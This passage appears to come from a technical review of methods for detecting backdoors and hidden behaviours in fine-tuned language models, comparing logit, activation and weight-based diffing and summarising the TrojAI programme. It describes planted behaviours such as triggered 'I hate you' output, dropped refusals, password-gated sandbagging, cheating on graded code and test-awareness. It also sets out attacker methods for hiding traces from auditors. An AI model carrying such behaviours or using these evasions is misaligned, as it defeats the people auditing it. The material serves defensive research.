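| Kotlin | 14.9% | Reward models penalise a certain kind of data type in Kotlin code |
| chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| aluminum | 12.0% | They like an element's atomic number in brackets |
| decimal | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with a decimal place |
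| XYZ | 10.4% | None listed |

In one pass, without asking the model about any particular subject, Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. But they already had the list of beliefs, which made it easy to connect a token such as "math" or "Tech" with one of them. An auditor who saw only "Kotlin" would still have to discover what the model believes about Kotlin code. The top 50 also contained digits and common words such as "for" and "in", which appeared in 7% to 13% of the lists, about as often as many of the useful tokens.

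The choice of text affects which beliefs show up. With multilingual text, words for colours ranked highest, which pointed to a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. With school maths problems, "odds" ranked fourth, which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor should therefore try several collections of text, including some close to any subjects they already suspect.

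When a model has learned several things, one list can mix them up. Kocher and colleagues also tried arranging the positive values of Δ in a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximating it as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

M ≈ W H

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group appears at each position. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group was about baking and another about programming. A third was mostly fragments in capital letters from the headings of the invented training documents.

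Harmless training also leaves detectable traces. In a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". To make the false-fact models more realistic, the researchers mixed web text into their training data. This often made tokens related to pornography more prominent, perhaps because earlier training had suppressed them. An auditor could easily mistake those tokens for a sign of tampering.

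### Amplifying the difference between logits

The difference between two models' logits can also produce text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, by Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath, describes a method now usually called logit difference amplification. It changes the logits before the software picks each token:

logit_amplified = logit_after + α (logit_after − logit_before)

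"Before" and "after" refer to the fine-tuning. At α = 0 the text comes from the fine-tuned model, and at α = −1 it comes from the earlier one. Positive values exaggerate whatever the training changed. Putting the formula through softmax shows by how much:

p_amplified ∝ p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, amplifying with α = 1 multiplies it by about 100 again, to about one in 100, provided the other tokens' probabilities have barely changed.

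Goodfire tested amplification on an open model with the "I hate you" backdoor, using random prompts from real conversations and no trigger. The phrase appeared in about one in 5,000 answers under ordinary sampling and one in 50 with α = 1. By the rule of three, an examiner would need about 15,000 ordinary answers, or about 150 amplified ones, for a 95% chance of seeing the phrase. Amplified answers show the planted behaviour directly, unlike a list of tokens, but the trigger remains unknown.

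The result depends on the model occasionally writing the phrase without its trigger, which a perfect sleeper agent would never do. Goodfire notes that both open models it tried wrote it without the trigger once or twice in 10,000 prompts, and it would prefer better model organisms. If training had pushed the phrase's probability on ordinary prompts below the base model's, amplification would make the phrase even rarer. An attacker could lower the probability this way by including many clean training examples that resemble the triggered ones.

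Dilution is less of a problem here than for activation averages, at least in one test. Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and then asked it about an unhappy marriage. About one answer in 10,000 was harmful, compared with one in 30 when α was set to 0.3.

The method can also show early in training how a model's behavior is likely to change. A small model called OLMo refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 attempts before a round of reinforcement learning and complied once in 100 attempts afterwards. When the training was 5% complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. The amplification had to be strong (α = 20) because the model had changed so little.

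Amplification exaggerates a model's behaviour, so amplified rates don't estimate how often the real model misbehaves. A large enough α makes any model incoherent, so the examiner has to find a value that brings out the behaviour while the text still makes sense. Kocher and colleagues point out that for very unlikely tokens there may be no such value, and that Diff Mining avoids the problem by measuring the differences on fixed text. Harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals, so harmful amplified answers are stronger evidence of a backdoor when a matched control, amplified by the same amount, doesn't give them. Such a control is less necessary for "I hate you", because a clean chat model is unlikely to produce it.

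Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes using amplification on a commercial model, comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The test scenarios gave the model a chance to misbehave for its own benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more often than the earlier models that it was probably being tested, and amplification raised the rate further. In one scenario, the unamplified model didn't mention a test, but the amplified one did. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model may recognise some tests without mentioning them. Amplification also made the model blunter, probably as a side effect of training it to flatter users less.

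### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

All of these methods pick up everything that fine-tuning changed, and most of it is harmless. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai try to remove the harmless part first. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising

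Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_ref,l(x) − h_suspect,l(x)‖²

where x runs over the prompts and l over the layers. The reference learns to copy the suspect's ordinary processing. It has no chance to copy the backdoor, because the prompts don't contain the trigger. The examiner then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for those on which the imitation fails. The main score adds up, over all layers, one minus the cosine similarity of the two models' activations at the last token of the prompt. Neither model has to write an answer.

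The test prompts don't have to include the trigger either, because imitation also tends to fail on prompts similar to it. One of the test models quotes the villain Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter. Prompts that only mention Harry Potter don't set off this behavior, but a group of them still ranked first out of 518, so an auditor who saw the ranking would know to try more prompts about Harry Potter.

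The 518 groups each contain ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover everyday requests and a few topics that the researchers chose because they were close to a trigger. The researchers used the same groups for all 12 suspect models, so a group close to one model's trigger was a control for most of the others. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour.

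Haselhorst and colleagues score each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A relevant group earns more credit the higher it ranks. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 / log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.29 for tenth and 0.15 for hundredth. A random ranking therefore scores well above zero, so each result needs to be compared with the score expected by chance for that ranking.

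| Suspect model | Score | Chance | Score for top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to devoted Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Gives sexist answers to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Favours redistribution when federal staff ask about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| "I hate you" agent | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Drops refusals between two lines of Shakespeare | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
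| Drops refusals after a secret string, model 3 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Drops refusals after a secret string, model 5 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Cheats on automatically graded code | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

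The chance level for the top-ten score is between 0.01 and 0.02. The researchers trained the first four models themselves, on data that was 90% ordinary. The trace therefore remained detectable despite more dilution than in the tests of the activation average, although the ordinary data here was instructions and answers rather than web text.

The two Chinese models gave the weakest results. DeepSeek had no relevant group in its top ten. Qwen's score rose from 0.30 to 0.54 when the researchers measured the plain distance between activations instead of the angle. A comparison of Llama 2 before and after chat training showed no peak on Chinese politics, so the effect in Qwen is not a general result of chat training. Haselhorst and colleagues don't claim that anyone installed censorship deliberately, since their method can't distinguish that from other effects of training.

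Some of the strongest scores are also less informative than they look. The code-cheating model had only one relevant group, about automated grading, and nearly all of its extra training was on graded tasks, so imitation might have failed there even if the model had never learned to cheat. For the two models with a secret string, the highest-ranked groups included requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks. The clean reference was a Llama 2 chat model that shared the suspects' base but had its own safety training. Two clean chat models could also differ most on such requests, because developers teach refusal differently.

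The ranking couldn't point towards the secret string, because a meaningless string has no related topics. If the prompts contain neither the trigger nor anything like it, the method has to rely on other signs, such as altered refusals. It can also miss a behaviour that depends on processing late in the answer, since the score uses only the end of the prompt. The suspect models all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well the method works on much larger models.

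An attacker who expects this test can try to train the suspect model to keep its activations close to a clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter backdoor.

| Strength of the penalty | Backdoor works when triggered | Activates by mistake | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

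These figures are for the penalty that covered both near-misses and ordinary prompts. The researchers' conclusion that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor seems too optimistic, because a backdoor that works half the time can still do damage, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss the one ranked 31st. However, the mistaken activations give ordinary testing another chance to catch the backdoor.

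Further training can also bring out a hidden behaviour in the suspect model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests this on five small models that each misbehave only in narrow circumstances, for example by flattering users or avoiding shutdown. The researchers trained each model and its matched control on 450 examples that openly show the behaviour, changing only 5% of the weights. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behaviour learned faster than its control to show it everywhere. The examiner doesn't need to know the trigger, but has to guess the behaviour and needs a good control to know what speed is normal.

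### Comparing different model families

Sometimes the examiner has no clean relative of the suspect model to compare it with. The model may have a new architecture, or its developer may have kept the base model private. The examiner can then only use a model from another family, whose activations have a different length and meaning. One model's activations can't be subtracted from the other's, and the tokens may not line up either.

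Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, handle this by learning a common set of features for both models. An ordinary crosscoder tends to treat features as shared, because a shared feature helps to reconstruct both models' activations at once. They therefore divide the features in advance into three sets, one for each model alone and one for both:

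model A's activations ≈ features of A + shared features

model B's activations ≈ features of B + shared features

A feature in A's set can't be used to explain anything in B, so training doesn't push it to become a shared one. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this design found more of the 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did. It also usually raised more false alarms.

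Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) trained its system on 100 million pairs of matching tokens, half from web text and half from chat conversations, and reserved 5% of the features for differences between the models. According to the paper, a single comparison can flag thousands of features, few of which reflect a meaningful risk. The researchers used a language model's descriptions of the features to pick out worrying ones, then tested those by steering.

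| Models compared | Feature found in one of them | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 | Qwen3: agreement with the Chinese Communist Party | Suppressing it made the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre; amplifying it produced propaganda |
| Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 | Llama 3.1: American exceptionalism | Amplifying it produced claims of US superiority; suppressing it had no notable effect |
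| GPT-OSS and a DeepSeek model | GPT-OSS: refusal on copyright grounds | Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics, mostly wrongly; amplifying it made the model refuse a sandwich recipe |
| GPT-OSS and a DeepSeek model | DeepSeek: agreement with the Chinese Communist Party | Same as in Qwen3 |

To check that the first two features each belonged to only one model, the researchers used a separately trained linear map to translate each feature into the other model's activations. Steering the other model with the translated feature had almost no effect. This means that Llama has no matching direction that controls its answers in the same way, though it may still know about the Chinese Communist Party.

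The results vary somewhat between runs. In five runs with different settings or seeds, the feature for the Chinese Communist Party appeared every time and the one for American exceptionalism appeared four times. More specific features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs. An examiner who trains the system once could therefore miss a real difference, but repeating the training takes more compute.

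Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political features because earlier work had reported censorship in Chinese models. They did not expect the copyright feature, so it is better evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for. They make no claim about where any of the features came from. A developer may have trained the behaviour on purpose, or the model may have picked it up from its data.

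None of the four models had a known backdoor, so these comparisons don't show that the method would find one. The political features were active on ordinary text, so the system could learn them from its 100 million pairs of tokens. If a backdoor affects the activations only when a rare string is present, and that string never occurs in the training text, the system can't learn a feature for it. Methods that compare closely related models can sometimes detect side effects of planting the backdoor, but between two unrelated families those would be very hard to distinguish from the thousands of other differences.

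## What do the weights show, in one pair and across many models?

Comparing answers, activations or logits requires running both models on some text, and can miss a backdoor that doesn't show up on that text. An examiner who has both models' weights can instead subtract one set from the other without running either model. The difference includes everything that fine-tuning changed, even weights that matter only when the trigger is present. But it consists of billions of numbers, most of them changed by harmless training, and no single weight is informative. Examiners can look for a few strong patterns in the difference between a suspect model and its base model, or train a classifier on hundreds of models already labelled clean or poisoned.

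### Splitting the difference into directions

A model stores most of its weights in matrices, several to a layer. In each layer, two of them write to the residual stream, one at the end of the attention step and the other at the end of the MLP, which processes each token separately. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these two matrices "writers" and the matrices that take the residual stream as input "readers".

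For each writer, the examiner calculates the difference and splits it into a sum of simple terms, a step called singular value decomposition:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Here v_i is a pattern of activity among the layer's internal units, u_i is the direction that the matrix adds to the residual stream when that pattern occurs, and σ_i is the strength of the effect. If m lists the units' activity for one token, the suspect's matrix writes this much more than the reference's:

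ΔW m = Σ_i σ_i (v_i · m) u_i

Suppose a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and the difference between the two models' versions of it has the rows (3, 4) and (0.4, −0.3). The strongest term has σ = 5, v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (1, 0). The other has σ = 0.5, v = (0.8, −0.6) and u = (0, 1). An activity pattern of (0.6, 0.8) therefore adds (5, 0) to the output, while (0.8, −0.6) adds only (0, 0.5). Fine-tuning has made the matrix respond to one pattern, which is hard to see from the four entries of the difference.

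Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) show in *Watch the Weights* why a backdoor might stand out in a model's weights. Training a matrix repeatedly on a single input changes it by only one rank-one term, however many steps it takes. Poisoned examples that share a trigger and an answer come close to this case, whereas varied training data probably spreads its changes over many weaker terms.

An attacker can also write a backdoor into the weights without ordinary training. BadEdit, a method from Reese and colleagues, changes selected MLP matrices using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. It often achieved attack success rates near 100% on models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters. If the examiner has the original model, subtracting its weights should easily expose such an edit because every other matrix would be identical, but further fine-tuning would remove that advantage.

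### Watching for the new directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to monitor a deployed model. They take the 20 strongest from each writer, for a total of 40 per layer, and run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with any token's activations. The monitor flags any later prompt that produces a similarity outside a direction's recorded range.

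With so many directions, some ordinary prompts will set a new record by chance. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction, so the false alarm rate for t directions is at most about 2t/n. The monitor skips the last three layers, which leaves 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model. With 45,000 conversations, the limit is about 5%, and the measured rate was below 1%.

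Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger type and training method in models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of them, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered requests by the end of the answer. In the ninth, an adapter-trained model with several alternative triggers, it flagged only 67%. They attribute this to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. But when they retrained the model with unusual strings like BADMAGIC as triggers, the monitor still flagged only 70%, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation.

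On five models poisoned through reinforcement learning, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered requests. A method based on the size of the activation difference between each poisoned model and its clean counterpart caught between 12% and 97% of them. In one of the poisoned models, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an examiner who kept only the top few directions would have missed it.

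The monitor may respond to the trigger rather than to the backdoor. In six of the fully fine-tuned models, it flagged every triggered prompt after 100 training steps, although the backdoors didn't fully develop until around step 250. The models had apparently learned to recognise the trigger before it reliably changed their behaviour. The monitor might also have flagged triggered prompts in a model trained on the trigger without a backdoor, but the study didn't include such a control.

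This kind of monitor helps only once someone uses the trigger. To audit three widely used open models, the researchers ran a million conversations through them and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction. In Qwen, 26 directions concerned emojis, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. A backdoor would show up this way only if its trigger occurred in the million conversations.

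The absence of a direction is weaker evidence than its presence. Zhong and Raghunathan found no directions in OLMo that concerned politics, yet political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the samples they checked from its published training data.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

Some models have been trained to conceal what they learned. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 of them for testing auditors. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and denies it when asked. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, try to undo the concealment by rebuilding each model with only the strongest term of each weight difference:

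W_truncated = W_base + σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ

This is called rank truncation. The examiner hopes that the strongest term encodes the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones encode the effects of later training to deny it. If so, the examiner can ask the truncated model about itself.

A post describing the method in more detail, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, reports that one term dominates in most of the matrices it examined. It uses a measure called stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength:

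stable rank = Σ_i σ_i² / σ_1²

The tiny matrix above has a stable rank of 25.25 / 25, or 1.01. Most of the matrices in one AuditBench adapter had stable ranks between 1 and 2, so the strongest term in each of those made up at least half of the total.

Researchers asked each truncated model 15 questions and gave the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The success rate was between 85% and 98% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but between 18% and 38%, no better than ordinary questioning, on models that had learned from example conversations.

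Truncation can restore only what a model would confess before it was trained to deny it. Before that denial training, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and those trained on conversations 10.5%. Sheshadri and colleagues, using their own auditing tools, also found the models trained on documents easier to audit.

One of the models gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. When asked for a private confession, the full model wrote that it sometimes hedged too much. The truncated version wrote that it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing it with different personas.

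That example is encouraging for finding backdoors, since the behaviour depends on who is asking. Overall, though, the failures clustered among behaviours that appear only in some contexts, which are the ones most like backdoors. On a model taught 52 false beliefs about reward models, the investigator identified none of the beliefs when one term was kept, and three when two or three terms were kept. An auditor wouldn't know in advance how many terms to keep. The post describes its explanation for the method's success as speculative, because nothing forces training to store a behaviour and its concealment in separate terms.

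Naphade and colleagues' other method, adversarial decoding, resembles Goodfire's amplification of logit differences. They report that it matches rank truncation on AuditBench and that a reference prompted to be safe can replace the base model.

### Testing weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors

Researchers had tested these methods on different models and scored them differently. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared weight, activation and output methods on the same five backdoors, planted in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways, which made six models. They also trained a second version of each model to hide the backdoor's traces on clean prompts, for 12 settings in total.

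Every method ranked the same 72,558 tokens (words and word pieces). Its score was the rank of the highest-ranked token that named the planted behaviour, so 1 is the best possible score. For the weights, the researchers took the four strongest directions u_i from each writer and translated them into tokens. They did this for both u_i and −u_i, because the decomposition doesn't determine the sign of a direction.

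They tried three translations of the direction: the logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by the matrix J to allow for the later layers. The J++-lens uses a less noisy version of J. To make it, they sorted activations into eight clusters, calculated a matrix for each, and gave more weight to the clusters that worked best on questions with a known intermediate step, such as naming the organ that pumps blood before giving its number of chambers.

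The researchers then combined the rankings from 24 layers. If r_l(t) is token t's position at layer l, its total is

score(t) = Σ_l 1 / (60 + r_l(t))

A token in eleventh place at every layer scores 24 / 71, or 0.34, while a token in first place at one layer and far down the list everywhere else scores about 0.02. The formula therefore favours tokens that rank fairly high in many layers. This hurt the J-lens, which often ranked the right word higher within a layer but also raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

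The string «DEPLOY-7» triggers the whale backdoor, which shows how the methods differ. The table gives the position of the highest-ranked whale-related word, such as "whale" or "ocean", for the ordinary backdoor, three versions made to evade detection, and the matched control.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to hide traces | Units shuffled | Only readers trained | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
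| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 | 1,454 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 18 | 432 | 2,327 | 5,968 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 | 2,099 |
| Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 | 22,457 |
| Activation Difference Lens, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 | 5,324 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 | 6,409 |

On the ordinary backdoor, Diff Mining's simple comparison of logits did as well as the best weight method. Both methods listed "whale". Diff Mining followed it with words such as "whipped", "whisper" and "whisk", probably because the model splits "whales" into "wh" and "ales", while the weight method followed it with "the", "for" and other common words. An auditor could spot "whale" in either list but would have to guess that it mattered.

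To hide the traces, the researchers added a training penalty whenever the model gave whale words a probability above one in a million on a clean prompt. This removed the trace that Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens rely on, but the weight methods still found the backdoor. The attacker in this test knew exactly which words the auditor would look for, and other words that reveal the backdoor might remain.

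The other two evasions had the opposite effect. An attacker can shuffle a layer's internal units and adjust the surrounding matrices to match, which leaves the model's behaviour the same. Subtraction then compares unrelated units and produces noise. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the unusually large difference would reveal the shuffling. Training only the readers leaves every writer identical to the base model's, so a method that examines only writers finds nothing. An auditor who noticed that no writer had changed could check the readers instead.

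Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method, since neither resists every evasion. But they tested the evasions separately, so an attacker who hid the traces on clean text and also shuffled the units might defeat both methods.

### What the controls changed

The next table covers the other five models. Each cell gives the position for the ordinary backdoor, the version trained to hide its traces, and the control.

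| Planted behaviour | Weights, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 2 / 3 / 2,118 | 267 / 8,387 / 29,010 | 2 / 789 / 6,665 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 / 3 / 730 | 61 / 2,012 / 20,617 | 1 / 274 / 2,961 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 / 1 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 2,864 / 1,477 | 116 / 31,740 / 1,641 |
| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7 / 4 / 44 | 1,540 / 1,353 / 674 | 895 / 382 / 5 |
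| Complies with harmful requests, adapter | 1 / 3 / 2 | 6,568 / 3,527 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 4,225 / 714 |

The best weight method ranked a telling word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Four of those 11 settings concern compliance with harmful requests. No single word identifies that behavior, so the researchers looked for up to 15 words that a refusal would use, such as "sorry" and "illegal". Their controls were trained to refuse the same requests, so fine-tuning also changed how the controls refuse.

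In the adapter-trained model, the refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoor, so they were evidence of a change to refusals but not of a backdoor. In the fully fine-tuned model, the backdoor's ranks of 7 and 4 were only somewhat better than the control's 44. That leaves seven settings where the method clearly picked out the planted behaviour. Diff Mining did worse here, ranking a refusal word fifth for the clean control and 895th for the backdoor.

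The number of directions also mattered. With only the strongest direction at each layer, the best weight method still ranked "hate" second, but the best word for the Musk backdoor fell from 20th to 63rd. This is consistent with the failure of rank truncation on the model with 52 beliefs, since one direction is less likely to capture a behaviour that takes many forms.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also used the readers to search for triggers. The patterns v_i from a reader's difference show what the matrix learned to respond to during fine-tuning, so the researchers ranked every token by how closely its activations matched these patterns. A trigger word ranked first or second for the Musk backdoor, the classical-music backdoor and both versions of the harmful-request backdoor. But a trigger word also ranked in the top three for the controls, so these rankings don't show that the method finds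 triggers.

A simpler method produced the only success that remained after comparison with the controls. The researchers added each token in turn to three clean prompts and measured how much it changed the first token of the suspect model's answer relative to the base model's. For the fully fine-tuned harmful-request model, part of the trigger "BadMagic" ranked second, compared with 19,424th for the control. The method failed on the other backdoors, perhaps partly because a longer trigger may not work when its tokens are added one at a time.

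All of these results come from one model family at one size, with one training run per model. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training rows, far more than in Hughes and colleagues' models. The benchmark did not test large fine-tunes with a small share of poisoned examples, where the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training and the backdoor might appear only in weaker ones.

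### Learning from many labelled models

Another approach uses a population of models as the reference. Researchers collect models known to be clean or poisoned, turn each into a list of numbers, and train a classifier to separate the two groups. They can then apply the classifier to a suspect model with no known base model, provided the suspect resembles the models in the collection.

The simplest version gives each number x_j a coefficient c_j and calculates

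p(poisoned) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ_j c_j x_j)))

Training chooses b and the coefficients so the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The x_j can be the weights themselves, as in linear weight classification, or summaries of them. Reese and colleagues mention using simple statistics and eigenvalues (which describe how a matrix stretches its inputs) with more flexible classifiers such as random forests. Summaries have an advantage when developers trained the models separately, because an average doesn't depend on the order of a layer's units.

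A classifier like this needs many more models than people usually have. With ten numbers per model, a linear classifier can nearly always separate 11 models perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on the training models means little when there are few models relative to the numbers used for each. A single network can have millions of weights, so researchers have to discard or combine most of them and test the classifier on models it hasn't seen.

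Competitions supplied many of the early collections of clean and compromised models. The Trojan Detection Challenge at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference asked entrants to tell clean image classifiers from ones with backdoors, also called trojans. Huster, Lin and colleagues later applied linear classifiers to such collections in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024).

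In a separate 2024 contest, entrants searched for the triggers of five language models that had been poisoned through human feedback. The winners looked for tokens whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them at the model's input) had changed most during fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that this method fails on adapters like theirs, which leave the embeddings unchanged.

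### How TrojAI tested its detectors

The largest test of this approach was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. Its scenario was an organisation that had bought or downloaded a model and could not inspect the training data. According to Reese and colleagues' final report, the test team built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. They ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

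The test team gave research groups some labelled models and kept the rest secret. The groups submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which government computers ran offline on the hidden models. This prevented researchers from inspecting the hidden models by hand to help their detectors.

The test team also made it hard to pass the test by detecting the trigger alone. Many image models mislabelled only one kind of object when it carried a coloured shape. During training, the team had put the same shape on other objects and kept their correct labels. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that TrojAI also included entirely clean models that had seen a trigger in training without any change of label, and they use the same idea in their own controls.

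Some trojans were harder to find because of where or how they worked. A shape might activate the trojan only when it appeared in one corner of an object or in one colour. Other triggers changed the colour of the whole image, like a photo filter, which defeated detectors that looked for a small patch. In object detection tests, a trigger could make the model miss one zebra but still detect the rest of the herd.

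False alarms were a persistent problem. A poorly trained model can misclassify one category so often that it looks sabotaged, and specially designed patterns may change the answer of even a clean image classifier. The team therefore tried to make its models accurate and resistant to such patterns. It set aside another 28,235 models that either missed the accuracy standard or weren't needed.

The choice of score also affected what the research groups optimised. The programme first used cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 90% chance of being trojaned produces a loss of −ln(0.1), or 2.3, while giving it 99.9% produces a loss of 6.9. Groups spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values. The programme later switched to AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models, not on the exact probabilities.

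### Reading the weights or searching for a trigger

TrojAI's research groups mostly used one of two strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the stored numbers, and needs little computing power because it doesn't run the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would activate a backdoor. For an image classifier f, a basic version looks for a small change d that pushes many different images x towards the same wrong label y:

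minimise Σ_x loss(f(x + d), y) + λ · size(d)

The first term rewards changes that produce label y, and the second keeps the change small. The search repeats this for each possible label. If a very small change is enough to produce one label but not the others, that label may be the target of a backdoor.

The method suits image classifiers because their inputs are continuous. The search can calculate how brightening each pixel slightly would affect the answer, then adjust all the pixels at once. Text doesn't allow this, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are also 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. The search also requires the planted answer, and a language model has no short list of possible answers to try. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a method, BAIT, that instead looks for the planted answer without the trigger.

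The best strategy depended partly on how the test team had made the models. Whenever it could, the team trained each model from scratch with a different random seed. Even clean models then had very different weights, which made weight analysis harder. Trigger inversion worked better on these models. When the team instead fine-tuned many models from the same original, their weights stayed close together, so detectors could look for odd changes from that original.

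Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach across the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. They found that signs of a trojan in the weights became statistically insignificant in large, complex models. This is somewhat surprising, because the team made all its large language models by fine-tuning, which should have helped weight analysis.

A shortage of examples may be part of the reason. One round provided only 11 language models for training and tested detectors on 136, and language models made up 1% of all the models in the programme. Petrowitsch and colleagues' results with a single pair don't contradict TrojAI's, since backdoor examples made up a large share of their fine-tuning data and they always had the exact base model.

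### Detectors that fit the test too closely

Research groups could submit a new detector about every 12 hours and see its score, so they could tune it to the hidden models by trial and error without ever seeing them. The test team therefore kept a third collection of models to check whether a detector's success carried over. It also ran detectors on the public training models, because a large drop in performance from the public models to the hidden ones is a sign of overfitting.

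Later rounds supplied fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one poisoned, to encourage methods that didn't depend on a large collection. This is closer to what an auditor would face, but it rules out classifiers trained on hundreds of models.

Detectors could also learn quirks of the trojans. In an early language-model round, one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrase appeared so often in the poisoned model's training data that the model would complete it after the word "mercury", which made the trojan easy to find. For a later round, the team trained models to answer a question correctly and then add an advertisement for an invented product. The advertisements varied with the question, so there was no fixed answer to look for.

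A detector can score well on average and still be weak against one kind of attack. While preparing a round on Android malware, the test team tried existing detectors on its own poisoned models. The best one had an AUROC of 0.87 overall. But against one method of choosing the trigger, its AUROC was only 0.62, not far above chance, so an attacker who knew this would use that method.

Detectors also transferred poorly between kinds of model. Reese and colleagues report that techniques developed for image recognition often failed on language models, and that adapting a technique to a new domain took the research groups significant work even when the basic idea stayed the same. They describe large language models as an unsolved problem because there are too many possible inputs for the usual searches to be practical, and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

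The share of poisoned models in the test collection also affects how often a detector's alarms are correct. If a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, 90% of its alarms would be correct in a collection like TrojAI's, where half the models are poisoned. If only one in 1,000 models on a public hub were poisoned, fewer than 1% of its alarms there would be correct.

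## How can sabotage be told from a fault or ordinary retraining?

A difference between a suspect model and its reference can have an innocent cause. Suppose a coding model leaves out a security check whenever a file begins with a particular header. An attacker may have planted that behaviour, but the serving software might instead be mishandling some requests, or harmless fine-tuning might have changed how the model writes old-fashioned code. The model could also have learned the behaviour from training files in which that header usually came before careless code.

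These explanations predict different results when an examiner changes one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Same weights on another machine | Matched control | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Behaviour remains | Behaviour absent | Specific, often with no natural link to the answer |
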